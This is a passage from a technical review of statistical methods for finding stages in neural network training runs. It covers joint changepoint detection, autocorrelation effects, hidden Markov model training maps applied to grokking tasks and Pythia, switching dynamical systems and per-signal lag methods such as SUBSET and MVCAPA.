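All these methods assume that the signals change together. To see what happens when they don't, take two noiseless signals, where signal $i$ jumps by $\delta_i$ after checkpoint $z_i$ and $z_1<z_2$. Cutting one signal at $t$ reduces its squared error by $t(T-t)/T$ times the squared difference between the means before and after the cut. For signal $i$ this gain is

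$$G_i(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\delta_i^2\,(T-z_i)^2\,t}{T(T-t)} & \text{if } t\le z_i,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\delta_i^2\,z_i^2\,(T-t)}{T\,t} & \text{if } t\ge z_i.\end{cases}$$

It rises up to the jump and falls after it. Between the two jumps, the total gain is therefore

$$G(t)=\delta_1^2z_1^2\left(\frac1t-\frac1T\right)+\delta_2^2(T-z_2)^2\left(\frac1{T-t}-\frac1T\right).$$

Both $1/t$ and $1/(T-t)$ are convex, and so is their weighted sum. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the best single boundary coincides with one of the two jumps. The same argument applies to any number of noiseless steps, since the total gain is convex between each pair of neighbouring jumps.

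For example, suppose we treat the changes in excluded loss and test loss in the modular-addition run as steps of equal height at checkpoints 14 and 94 of 400 (epochs 1,400 and 9,400). The total gain is then 22.0 at the first checkpoint, 39.7 halfway between them and 73.5 at the second. A joint analysis with one boundary would choose epoch 9,400, because a step of a given height has a larger gain nearer the middle of the series.

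The best boundary for the "joint" transition depends on how the signals are scaled and how the checkpoints are spaced. If the step in excluded loss were more than 2.3 times as high as the other step after scaling, the best boundary would move 8,000 epochs earlier, to epoch 1,400. It would also move there if the steps were equal but the 400 checkpoints were evenly spaced in logarithmic time between epochs 100 and 40,000. The two changes would then lie near checkpoints 176 and 303, with gains of about 117 and 98.

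Allowing several boundaries can preserve the separate times at which the two signals change. After a boundary at checkpoint 94, adding one at checkpoint 14 reduces the remaining error by $11.9\,\delta_1^2$. With two signals and 400 checkpoints, the penalty $(d+1)\log T$ is 18, so steps of one noise standard deviation would yield only the later boundary, while steps of two would yield both. More generally, if the stages on either side are long, two changes $L$ checkpoints apart are kept separate only when $L\delta^2$ exceeds the penalty. Joint analysis thus tends to merge changes that are faint or close together. Even when it keeps both boundaries, it doesn't identify which signal produced each one, as models with a separate lag for each signal do.

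When many signals share a boundary $t$, each signal's gain falls by about $\delta_i^2$ for every checkpoint between $t$ and that signal's own step at $z_i$, as long as the two are close. If all the steps are close together, the total gain is approximately a constant minus $\sum_i\delta_i^2|t-z_i|$. This is largest at the weighted median of the change times $z_i$, with weights $\delta_i^2$, so the joint boundary resembles the median of voted boundaries, except that clearer signals count for more.

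Bai remarks that when series break at different times, his method can be seen as estimating the mean of the break dates. That is reasonable for many symmetrically scattered breaks, since their mean and median coincide, but it is wrong for two steps. In a simulation by Wang and Samworth, 32 series each changed at a random time within ten points of a common date. Summing squared statistics located that date with a typical error of 7.0 points.

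### Gradual transitions can produce a date in between

Signals in training often change gradually, and then the result for steps no longer holds. Suppose each signal has long plateaus before and after the transition, and let $y_i(t)$ be how far it has risen from the first plateau towards a final height of $\delta_i$. Moving the boundary one checkpoint later changes the total squared error by about

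$$\sum_i\left[y_i(t)^2-(\delta_i-y_i(t))^2\right]=\sum_i\delta_i\left(2y_i(t)-\delta_i\right).$$

The best boundary is where this sum changes from negative to positive. For one signal, that is the halfway point of the rise. For two signals of equal height $\delta$, it is where $y_1+y_2=\delta$. If their rises overlap and are equally steep, the boundary is midway between their halfway points.

For example, take a run of 400 checkpoints in which two signals each rise by 1 over 60 checkpoints, with halfway points at checkpoints 180 and 220. Splitting the run at checkpoint 200 gives a total gain of 159.0, compared with 150.8 for a split at 180 or 220. If the signals instead jump by 1 at 180 and 220, a split at 200 gives a smaller gain (162.0) than a split at either jump (165.3).

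A moving average over 60 checkpoints turns sudden steps in the signals into gradual rises. Smoothing before the search can therefore produce a single boundary between the steps, even when the original signals don't support one there. The smoothing window should be shorter than any lag between signals that the researcher wants to preserve. If the transitions themselves are gradual and overlap, their midpoint may adequately summarize when the network changed, but it doesn't show the order in which the signals responded.

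### Autocorrelation and short runs

The cost functions and thresholds so far treat the noise at each checkpoint as independent. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a signal can stay above or below its average for a while without a new stage. Reusing one random seed for every LLC estimate, as Hoogland and colleagues did, also makes the errors at neighbouring checkpoints more alike. A detector that assumes independence can falsely flag these slow fluctuations as stages.

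A simple model gives the size of the problem. If the correlation between neighbouring values is $\phi$ and declines geometrically with distance, the variance of a long segment's mean is larger than under independence by the factor

$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

With $\phi=0.5$ the factor is 3, and a test at a fixed checkpoint with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 26%. With $\phi=0.9$ the factor is 19 and the actual rate is 65%. At that value, 400 checkpoints contain about as much information about a mean as 21 independent ones, so saving checkpoints more often would add little.

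Smoothing the signals raises the false-alarm rate, even when the original noise is independent. A five-checkpoint moving average raises it from 5% to 38%. Estimating the noise from differences between neighbouring smoothed values raises it further, to about 70%, because smoothing makes these differences especially small. Noise estimates should therefore come from the unsmoothed signals. Smoothing is usually unnecessary before a mean-shift analysis anyway, because each segment's mean already averages out the noise.

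Autocorrelation also makes the estimated dates less accurate. In simulations of 2,000 time points, Wang and Samworth report that their method's typical error is about 2.7 points when the noise is independent, 6.1 when the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.32, and 30.1 when it is 0.55. They call the method robust to this dependence, and an error of 30 points is small relative to 2,000, but an elevenfold increase would matter to a researcher measuring the lag between two signals.

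Shuffling the series, as E-Divisive does, makes ordinary drift appear significant because it breaks up the slow fluctuations, so the shuffled series look much steadier than the real one. Matteson and James assume independent observations and say that their resampling would have to change to account for dependence over time.

Cai and colleagues measured how correlation between observations affects three other methods that assume independence. The methods compare checkpoints using a nearest-neighbour graph, a kernel and pairwise distances, respectively. In simulations where the data's distribution didn't change, all three had about the intended 5% false alarm rate when observations were independent. When neighbouring observations were correlated, and the correlation varied over time around an average of 0.5, every simulated series produced a false alarm. When a series of 800 points had three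 real changes in its mean, the methods reported averages of 110 to 225 changes.

Their own method compares the data in two adjacent windows that slide along the series. It uses randomly chosen pairs of signals, which limits dilution by irrelevant ones. It sets the threshold by multiplying local differences in the data by random numbers in a way that preserves the dependence between neighbouring observations. In the same no-change simulations, its false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 6%.

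The researchers then applied all four methods to recordings from a mouse's brain. The data covered 265 recording units in the hippocampal formation over about 21 minutes, divided into 37,985 time bins. Their method found 50 changes. The other three found 890, 1,447 and 1,590, often marking several changes in quick succession where theirs marked one.

Nobody knows the true number of changes in these recordings, so the comparison alone can't show that 50 is right. The simulations make it likely that most of the additional changes are false. But when Cai and colleagues varied the window length and one other setting, only 22 of the 50 changes had a match in every configuration.

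Brain recordings differ from training signals, but smooth training curves have the same property that caused errors in the other methods. A researcher can't apply the solution unchanged, however, because it needs long windows. For 400 observations, the suggested window is roughly 27 to 54 observations on each side of a candidate boundary. On the evenly spaced grid of the modular-addition run, that would rule out the boundary at epoch 1,400, which is only the 14th checkpoint.

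For runs of a few hundred checkpoints, a rougher correction is to multiply the penalty by $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, with $\phi$ estimated within stages. At $\phi=0.5$, the penalty for four signals rises from 30 to 90. Another option is the autoregressive cost function that Truong and colleagues describe, which predicts each value from the previous ones and looks for changes in that relationship. It requires estimating more parameters in each segment, so it needs longer stages.

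Changepoint detection is difficult with very few checkpoints. With 19 independent checkpoints, like those in Rahbar's analysis of Pythia, a jump after the fifth must be about $1.6\sigma$ high to reach $\lambda=9$. With 400 checkpoints, a jump a quarter of the way through needs to be only $0.35\sigma$ high. A Gaussian cost with four signals would need 28 parameters to describe two stages.

It also helps to check how much the boundaries depend on the penalty. Yu does this in *Comparing and Evaluating Changepoint Methods with ggchangepoint* for a simulated series of 500 points with two true changes. Increasing the penalty from 6.2 to 62 produces only two divisions, and the correct one is best for every penalty above about 9.4. Yu's software accepts only one signal for this check, but the same principle applies to a stack because its total cost is also a single number.

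For series of around a hundred points, an extension of dynamic programming described by Truong and colleagues can return several of the best divisions. A boundary that appears in nearly all of them is more credible than one that appears in only a few. If the divisions differ mainly in whether they place a boundary at one signal's change or another's, one signal may lag the other, which the single best division would not show.

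## Hidden Markov models fitted to many training metrics

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can describe many runs with the same few states, each with its own typical signal values. Researchers can then see whether two runs went through the same stages, whether one skipped a stage, and how long each stage lasted. Changepoint detection can't establish whether stages in two runs are the same, because it estimates new means for every segment of every run.

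In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted HMMs to groups of runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They wanted to know why models learn much faster with some seeds than with others.

### Fourteen statistics per checkpoint

An HMM fitted directly to the weights would have far too many parameters, so Hu and colleagues reduce each checkpoint to 14 statistics. Nine describe how the weights and biases are distributed: the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights), the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the ratio of the two norms, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases. The other five describe what the weight matrices do to their inputs: the trace (the sum of a weight matrix's diagonal, not the Hessian trace), the largest singular value (the most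 a matrix can stretch an input), the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of the singular values.

None of these statistics measures the loss, the curvature, the LLC or what a probe can read. Several also overlap. For example, when the mean weight is close to zero, the variance of the weights carries nearly the same information as the $L_2$ norm. The experiments are therefore better evidence about combining related signals than about combining different kinds of signals, although researchers could add the loss or the LLC without changing the method.

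Hu and colleagues z-normalise each statistic within its run, then stack the results into a vector $y_t$ for each checkpoint. If $s_t$ is the state at checkpoint $t$, the model gives a run of $T$ checkpoints the probability

$$p(y_{1:T},s_{1:T})=p(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N(y_t;\mu_{s_t},\Sigma_{s_t}).$$

The first product contains the transition probabilities. The next state depends only on the present one, which is the Markov property. The second product contains the emission probabilities. In state $k$, the statistics follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$.

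### An example with two metrics and three states

An example model has three states, A, B and C, and two standardised metrics, the weight norm and the largest singular value. The metrics have means $(1,-1)$ in A, $(1,1)$ in B and $(-1,1)$ in C. In each state, they are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The run starts in A. At each checkpoint in A or B, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to the next with probability 0.1. Once it reaches C, it stays there.

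| Checkpoint | Weight norm | Largest singular value | Most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | A |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | A |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | B |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | B |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | C |

Checkpoint 3 is ambiguous. Its values are 2.2 times as likely under B as under A, but staying in A is nine times as likely as moving to B. Given only the first three checkpoints, the probability that it belongs to B is 0.20. Checkpoint 4 clearly belongs to B, so the run must have moved from A to B at checkpoint 3 or 4, and the transition probabilities are the same either way. Only the emission probabilities now matter, so the probability that checkpoint 3 belongs to B rises to 0.69.

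How an HMM handles lag between metrics depends on the number of states. Here the two metrics change at different times, and the model gives the period between the changes its own state instead of averaging the two times. With only two states, it would probably have to group that period, B, with either A or C, and one of the changes would no longer be marked as a stage boundary.

### Fitting the model and drawing the map

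In practice nobody knows the means, covariances and transition probabilities. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates them from all the runs together. Starting from a rough guess, it calculates $\gamma_t(k)$, the probability that checkpoint $t$ belongs to state $k$ given the whole run. It then re-estimates each state's mean as a weighted average,

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_t\gamma_t(k)\,y_t}{\sum_t\gamma_t(k)},$$

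and updates the covariances and transition probabilities in a similar way. Repeating the two steps never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, so different starting guesses may lead to different states.

Hu and colleagues choose the number of states that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on a held-out 20% of the runs. The BIC is $-2\log L+q\log n$, where $L$ is the likelihood, $q$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations.

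They then draw a "training map", a diagram with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition that occurs in at least one run. To label the arrows, they measure how strongly each metric influences the probability of state $k$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\log p(s_t=k\mid y_{1:t})}{\partial y_t}\right|=\left|\Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_k-y_t)-\sum_h p(s_t=h\mid y_{1:t})\,\Sigma_h^{-1}(\mu_h-y_t)\right|.$$

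At checkpoint 3 in the example, the influences on state B are 0 for the weight norm and 6.4 for the largest singular value. The weight norm's influence should be 0, since A and B differ only in the largest singular value. When the model is certain of state $k$, the two terms cancel and every metric has zero influence, so the ranking is informative mainly near boundaries. Hu and colleagues average the influences over runs and list the top three metrics for each transition, along with the change in each metric's mean.

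### Forty runs of each task

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each of four tasks. Two of the tasks produce grokking. They are the modular addition task of Nanda and colleagues and sparse parities, in which the answer depends on only 3 of 40 input bits. The other two are standard image-classification tasks, CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

On modular addition, the model with the best BIC has six states. Every run starts in state 1 and reaches a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs go directly from 1 to 3, while slower ones pass through state 2, or through 5 and then 2. The $L_2$ norm is the most important metric for these transitions. Its mean is 1.68 standard deviations lower in state 3 than in state 1. This drop is larger than the one for state 2 (0.59) and smaller than the one for state 5 (2.08).

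These states match the known phases only loosely. The network memorises its training data within state 1, as the training loss falls to nearly zero and the validation loss rises. The HMM therefore has no boundary at the drop in training loss, although this is one of the easiest events to date from the loss itself. The first boundary comes when the weight norm has fallen. In the run of Nanda and colleagues, the squared weights began to fall as memorisation ended, so the end of state 1 may mark the same change, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the dates.

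The results for sparse parities were similar. Fast runs went directly from state 2 to state 5 as the $L_2$ norm decreased, and slow ones went through state 0, where the norm increased. On the image tasks, all 40 runs followed the same path.

The differences between tasks depended on the training setup. Removing batch normalisation and residual connections, two features that stabilise training, from the CIFAR-100 network produced a fork in its map. Runs that took one branch converged at step 3,530 on average, compared with step 7,260 for runs that took the other. For modular addition, Hu and colleagues did the opposite, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches. The networks then converged about 30 times faster, and all followed one path.

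The HMM can also reveal differences between training runs that don't show up in the loss. Hu and colleagues applied it to five published training runs of the language model BERT. The average weight moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, then converged to about the same value in all five. The HMM represents this as a fork, but the pretraining loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run.

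### What the convergence results measure

Hu and colleagues calculated the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state. They used these shares in a linear regression to predict convergence time, the first time that validation accuracy passes a threshold such as 0.9. They define a detour state as one that some runs skip and that has a positive coefficient in this regression. States 2 and 5 are detour states in modular addition.

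The measure of success is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in convergence time that the regression explains. Even useless predictors explain some variation by chance. The shares of $K$ states add up to 1, so they amount to $K-1$ predictors. With 40 runs, the expected $R^2$ from pure noise is therefore $(K-1)/39$.

| Task | States | Forked map | $R^2$ | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
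| Modular addition | 6 | Yes | 0.977 | 0.13 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | No | 0.514 | 0.05 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | Yes | 0.961 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | No | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Yes | 0.905 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 6 | No | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The values for ordinary CIFAR-100 and MNIST are no better than noise. When all runs visit the same states for about the same time, the share of time spent in each state hardly varies and can't explain much. In stabilised modular addition, however, small differences in these shares still account for about half of the variation.

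A high $R^2$ does not mean that the HMM dates boundaries accurately. Suppose run $i$ converges at time $c_i$ and the HMM always places a boundary $\ell$ epochs later. The share of the run before the boundary is $(c_i+\ell)/T$, where $T$ is now the run's length in epochs, so

$$c_i=T\times\text{share}_i-\ell.$$

The regression fits perfectly for any value of $\ell$, so a boundary that was always 5,000 epochs late would still give an $R^2$ of 1. The shares also come from the entire run, including the part after convergence, and Hu and colleagues point out that they are not forecasting. A run that converges late will spend longer in the states before convergence.

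For the same reason, the regression does not establish that detour states cause slow learning. Changing normalisation and batch size altered both the map and the learning speed, so those changes also don't show whether detour states are a cause or a symptom of slow learning.

### The comparison with a single metric

In an appendix to the study, the researchers compare the full HMM with one fitted to the $L_2$ norm alone. They chose this norm partly in hindsight, because it was among the most important metrics in their main results. In six training setups, the BIC selected 5 to 15 states for the $L_2$ norm alone and 3 to 6 for all 14 metrics. They also tried k-means clustering, which groups similar checkpoints regardless of their order. It used 16 clusters, the maximum they allowed, in five of the six setups.

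Hu and colleagues prefer fewer states because each one is then easier to interpret. But the BIC may explain part of the difference. With 14 metrics and a full covariance matrix, each state has 14 means, 14 variances and 91 covariances. Adding a seventh state would add 132 parameters, including the new transition probabilities, while going from 15 to 16 states in the single-metric model adds only 33. The penalty for each additional state is therefore four times as high in the full model. More metrics also provide more evidence for a state, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation, but having fewer states doesn't by itself show that the boundaries are better.

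The comparison does not cover the timing of the boundaries or the prediction of convergence, so it does not show whether the 14 metrics locate transitions better than the $L_2$ norm does.

### Later uses on language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 50 training runs of Pythia language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. It used five states for every size so that the sizes could be compared, and five was close to the best number by BIC for each. The maps were linear for every run except seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. These were also the runs with loss spikes and unusually poor final accuracy. Both entered state 2 early, never made the normal transition to state 3, and later returned to an earlier state. Their states began to differ from those of the other runs long before their benchmark scores fell.

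The table gives the average step of each boundary, in thousands, and the $R^2$ for predicting final accuracy from the time spent in each state. The average boundary steps for the largest model exclude the two outliers.

| Parameters | Boundary 1 | Boundary 2 | Boundary 3 | Boundary 4 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 | 38 | 72 | 108 | 0.75 |
| 31 million | 7 | 42 | 69 | 104 | 0.64 |
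| 70 million | 6 | 28 | 58 | 94 | 0.41 |
| 160 million | 2 | 18 | 61 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 410 million | 18 | 35 | 73 | 114 | 0.99 |

With ten runs and five states, noise alone gives an average $R^2$ of 0.44, so the regressions for the four smaller sizes are weak evidence at best. The 0.99 for the largest model is far above chance, but it depends heavily on the outliers. Judging by the values listed for each seed, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation.

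The states can transfer between model sizes. When van der Wal and colleagues fitted an HMM to the 31-million-parameter runs and used it to label the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model, the $R^2$ was 0.97. With an HMM fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs, it was only 0.18. The method was less useful as an early warning of low final accuracy, because reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

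It is also unclear whether the boundaries correspond to known transitions. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and several other circuits form in Pythia between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Only the first HMM boundary comes close to that period, and the other three come much later. They leave the question open and suggest that answering it may require experiments that intervene in training, because the early transitions happen at nearly the same time in every seed.

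In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used the same 14 metrics to study the order of the training data. They trained Pythia models on the same text in four orders: random, by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They fitted one HMM to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders, trying every number of states from 1 to 20. Five states scored best on both the BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises parameters less heavily.

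The model went through the same sequence of states under all four data orders, but the time it spent in each state varied. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, lengthened the second phase. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that the order of the data does not create new stages, at least none that a five-state hidden Markov model can detect.

### When a smooth trend becomes several states

That conclusion depends on whether the five states are real stages. An HMM, like changepoint detection with constant segments, can represent a drifting signal such as a weight norm only as a series of constant levels.

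If a metric rises in a straight line over 400 checkpoints, without noise or boundaries, dividing it into $K$ equal states reduces the spread within each state by a factor of $K$. Adding one more state therefore improves the first term of the BIC by about $800\log(1+1/K)$, less a small cost for the extra transition, and increases the parameter penalty by $(2K+3)\log 400$. The improvement exceeds the increase in the penalty until there are about seven states, so selecting the number of states by BIC would give about seven stages in a run that has only one.

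The published maps show signs that steady drift in the metrics produced some of the boundaries. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms rise at every transition, and Hu and colleagues describe the learning as smooth. In the smallest Pythia model, the last four states last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, very close to the equal lengths expected from a steady trend. The larger Pythia models have less regular spacing, so drift may not explain all their boundaries. Drift could also explain why all four data orders share a sequence of states, since any runs whose norms change steadily in the same direction will pass through the same states in the same order. Agreement between the BIC and the AIC doesn't rule out drift, because both are used only to compare HMMs with constant means.

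A researcher can check whether an HMM's states reflect real stages by fitting the HMM to artificial curves that have the same overall trend and noise as the real signals but no boundaries. If the BIC selects as many states for these curves as for the real signals, the states in the real run are not evidence of stages. A researcher can also test whether the states predict something that the HMM did not use. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) did this in a different setting, fitting a latent-state model to the weights of models trained on data from successive periods. The trained models generalised better to periods in the same state than to periods across a boundary. For training stages, one could train a probe at one checkpoint and test whether it works better on other checkpoints in the same state than on equally distant ones in the next.

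The Markov property is also unrealistic. If a run stays in a state with probability $a$ at each checkpoint, the length of the stay follows a geometric distribution, with mean $1/(1-a)$ and a standard deviation almost as large. The second state of the smallest Pythia model lasts about 33 checkpoints, so the assumption implies a standard deviation of about 32, but the boundaries on either side vary between seeds by only one to four checkpoints. This probably has little effect on the estimated boundary dates when the signals are clear, because a transition lowers the log-likelihood by only a few units. It matters more when the signals are faint, because the model cannot use the regular timing of earlier runs.

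The number of covariance parameters is less of a problem with a small set of signals. A three-state HMM fitted to the loss, Hessian trace, probe score and LLC has 50 parameters. A single run of 400 checkpoints could be enough to estimate them, provided that no state is very short. With 14 metrics, a state needs at least 15 checkpoints across all runs for its covariance matrix to be invertible, and many more for a reliable estimate. Fitting many seeds together helps a great deal, but few researchers can train a large model 40 times.

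### Letting signals move within a stage

A switching linear dynamical system removes the assumption of constant means. It gives each stage a rule for how the signals change from one checkpoint to the next. In the formulation of Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, there is a discrete state $s_t$, as in an HMM, and also a continuous hidden state $x_t$:

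$$x_{t+1}=A_{s_{t+1}}x_t+b_{s_{t+1}}+v_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+d+w_t,$$

where $v_t$ and $w_t$ are Gaussian noise. The matrix $A$ and vector $b$ depend on the stage, and $C$ and $d$ connect the hidden state to the measured signals.

With one signal, $A=1$ and $b=0.0025$ describe a straight rise from 0 to 1 over 400 checkpoints. This model needs only one state for that ramp, which an HMM would cut into seven. With $A=0.95$ and $b=0$, the signal shrinks by 5% at each checkpoint, so it falls steeply at first and then levels off. A boundary now marks a change in $A$ or $b$, so a steep fall followed by a plateau can count as one stage, whereas Hoogland and colleagues' plateau rule would divide it.

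The autoregressive HMM is a simpler version that uses the measured signals themselves in place of $x_t$. Hu and colleagues suggest trying it on training runs. It also accounts for correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, which causes false boundaries in ordinary changepoint detection. With four signals, it has 30 parameters per state, compared with 14 in an ordinary HMM.

The standard switching model still has the geometric stage lengths of an HMM. Linderman and colleagues developed a recurrent version in which the probability of a switch depends on $x_t$, so a stage can end when the signals reach a certain region. They tested it on a simulated object that moves around an oval track under four different rules. The recurrent model recovered the four rules and could generate similar laps. The standard model generated very different paths because it switched rules at random times, regardless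 of the object's position. Some transitions in training may also depend on the signals reaching a certain region. Hu and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that grokking occurs when the weight norm reaches a particular range, and a recurrent model could represent that directly.

### Merging two kinds of brain recording

Neuroscientists have used switching models to combine signals that differ in type and time scale. *Unsupervised learning of multiscale switching dynamical system models from multimodal neural data* (Kim, Hsieh and Shanechi, 2025) combines the spikes of individual neurons with local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells. The model gives the spikes a Poisson distribution, because they are counts, and the field potentials a Gaussian one. Both signals depend on the same hidden brain state and regime, and a regime is the equivalent of a training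 stage.

The spike counts came every 10 milliseconds and the field measurements every 50. Between field measurements, the model treats the field values as missing and updates its estimate from the spikes alone. The same approach would suit an LLC estimated at every tenth checkpoint and a loss recorded at all of them. It avoids interpolating the LLC, which would create artificial ramps, and discarding most of the loss values.

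One kind of signal can still dominate the result because of its statistical form, however little information it carries. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the log-likelihood of the field potentials by a weight $\tau$:

$$\log f(n_t,y_t\mid x_t,s_t)=\log f(n_t\mid x_t,s_t)+\tau\log f(y_t\mid x_t,s_t),$$

where $n_t$ stands for the spike counts and $y_t$ for the field potentials.

In 30 simulated systems with two known regimes, a merged model of spikes and field potentials identified the regime more accurately than models of either signal alone. In simulations without switching, merging improved the estimate of the hidden state by 32% over spikes alone and by 78% over field potentials alone. Kim and colleagues also used motor cortex recordings from two monkeys reaching for targets. In both datasets, the merged model decoded the animals' movements better than either single-signal model.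 The true regimes in these recordings are unknown, so these results do not test boundary detection.

Some of the gain may come from the merged models having more channels, rather than from combining different kinds of signal. In the simulations, for example, the merged model used 30 neurons plus 30 field signals, while the others used 30 of one kind. A comparison with 60 neurons would separate the two effects. In the monkey experiments, the researchers chose the weight $\tau$ by checking which value best decoded movement on part of the training data. Doing this for a neural network would require an outcome to predict, such as convergence time, and the value of $\tau$ that gives the best predictions may not give the most accurate boundary times.

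Each simulated system also had a single regime variable, so both signals changed regime at the same moment. The results therefore indicate how much merging signals can help when there is no lag between them. They don't cover cases like modular addition, where there is a long lag between excluded loss and test loss.

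## Methods that keep track of which signal changed and when

A merged list of boundaries gives the epoch of each boundary but not which signals changed there. A boundary at epoch 9,400 could mean that the loss, the curvature and a probe score all changed, or that only one of them did. This matters mainly when the signals respond to different events, because a researcher then can't tell from the list what kind of change to look for at each boundary.

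Hu and colleagues' training maps rank signals by their influence on each transition, but only after the HMM has given all the signals the same date. Other methods estimate the date and which signals changed together, and some also estimate a lag for each signal. This requires more evidence because, with four signals, any of 15 combinations could have changed at each boundary. Good fits by chance therefore become more likely, and the penalties have to be higher.

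### Finding the signals that changed

Tickle, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure*, developed a method called SUBSET to study monthly counts of terrorist attacks in 12 world regions, where a change could affect one region or all of them. Let $D_i(t)$ be the reduction in signal $i$'s squared error from a cut at checkpoint $t$, divided by the variance of its noise. For a set $A$ containing $|A|$ signals, the evidence for a boundary is

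$$\sum_{i\in A}D_i(t)-\min\left(\beta+\alpha|A|,\;K\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty for a boundary, $\alpha$ the penalty for each affected signal, and $K$ a cap on the total. SUBSET looks for the checkpoint and the set with the most evidence, and places a boundary if the result is positive. Below the cap it doesn't need to try every set, because the best one contains exactly those signals for which $D_i(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$.

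Tickle and colleagues recommend $\alpha=2\log d$ for $d$ signals and $K=\beta+d+\sqrt{2\beta d}$. With four signals, $\alpha$ is 2.8, and for 400 checkpoints their theory suggests a $\beta$ of about 12. If a cut reduces the four errors by 15, 9, 1.5 and 0.5, the evidence is $(15-2.8)+(9-2.8)-12\approx 6.4$, so SUBSET places a boundary and lists the first two signals as changed. The ordinary joint objective would miss this boundary because the total reduction of 26 is below its penalty of 30.

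The cap helps SUBSET detect faint changes in many signals, but above the cap, the method labels every signal as affected. With 12 signals and the same $\beta$, this happens once five or six of them clearly change. With four signals, the cap never applies at these settings, so SUBSET always returns a specific set.

In one simulation, Tickle and colleagues used 12 series of 1,000 points with three changes, each of which shifted the same two series by one noise standard deviation. SUBSET missed 0.14 of the three changes on average, while a method that averages the evidence from all the series missed 1.10. Their tests of whether SUBSET picks the right series all used 200 or more series, of which 0.5% changed. In those tests, it rarely included unaffected series. They warn that when there are several boundaries, a strong change in a series can mask a nearby one, so the sets of affected series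 are less reliable than the dates of the changes. They therefore add a final step that reanalyses each series separately, allowing changes only at the dates already found.

SUBSET takes the same stack of signals as joint changepoint detection, but each signal can have its own statistical model. For example, a probe score is a count of correct answers, while an LLC estimate is continuous with roughly Gaussian noise. SUBSET treats the signals' errors as independent, but training signals often share errors, and *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (2020) shows that ignoring correlation between series makes subtle changes harder to detect.

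### A lag for each signal

SUBSET assigns the same change time to all the affected signals. *Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection* (Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2019) presents MVCAPA, which also estimates how late each one responds. MVCAPA looks for periods in which some of the signals depart from their usual behaviour and later return to it. For each period, it reports the start, the end, the affected signals, and a delay for each of them at the start and the end, up to a maximum of $w$ time points.

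Suppose a signal is usually 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. Fitting a separate mean to a period of $n$ checkpoints reduces the squared error by $n\bar y^2$, where $\bar y$ is the signal's mean in that period. If an event lasts 30 checkpoints but one signal rises to 1 only for the last 20, the reduction is $30\times(2/3)^2\approx13.3$. Starting that signal's period ten checkpoints later raises the reduction to 20. The gain of 6.7 exceeds the extra penalty of about $2\log(w+1)$, which is 4.8 for $w=10$, so the method would report the lag.

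Allowing longer lags makes weak responses harder to detect. In the modular-addition run, 80 checkpoints separate the rise in excluded loss from the drop in test loss. With four signals, a maximum lag of $w = 80$ would raise the penalty for each affected signal from 2.8 to about 11.6. Computing time is less of an obstacle because it grows only in proportion to $w$.

Fisch and colleagues simulated series of 5,000 points with anomalous periods about 20 points long. The table gives the average error, in time points, for the periods that all the methods in their comparison detected.

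| Series | True lags | No lag allowed | Up to 10 allowed | Up to 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.11 | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| 10 | Up to 10 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| 100 | None | 0.01 | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| 100 | Up to 10 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.57 |

With ten series, allowing for lags up to the correct maximum reduces the error by about a quarter, but allowing for lags when there are none makes it 21 times as large. A researcher should therefore have some reason to expect a lag, such as a consistent delay in earlier runs. When lags are present, Fisch and colleagues found that setting the maximum too long harms detection less than setting it too short.

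MVCAPA assumes that signals return to normal after a change, but most changes in training are permanent. It could still work on the slopes of the signals, which are nonzero only briefly when a signal moves from one plateau to another. This would not work for a signal that keeps drifting at a changing rate.

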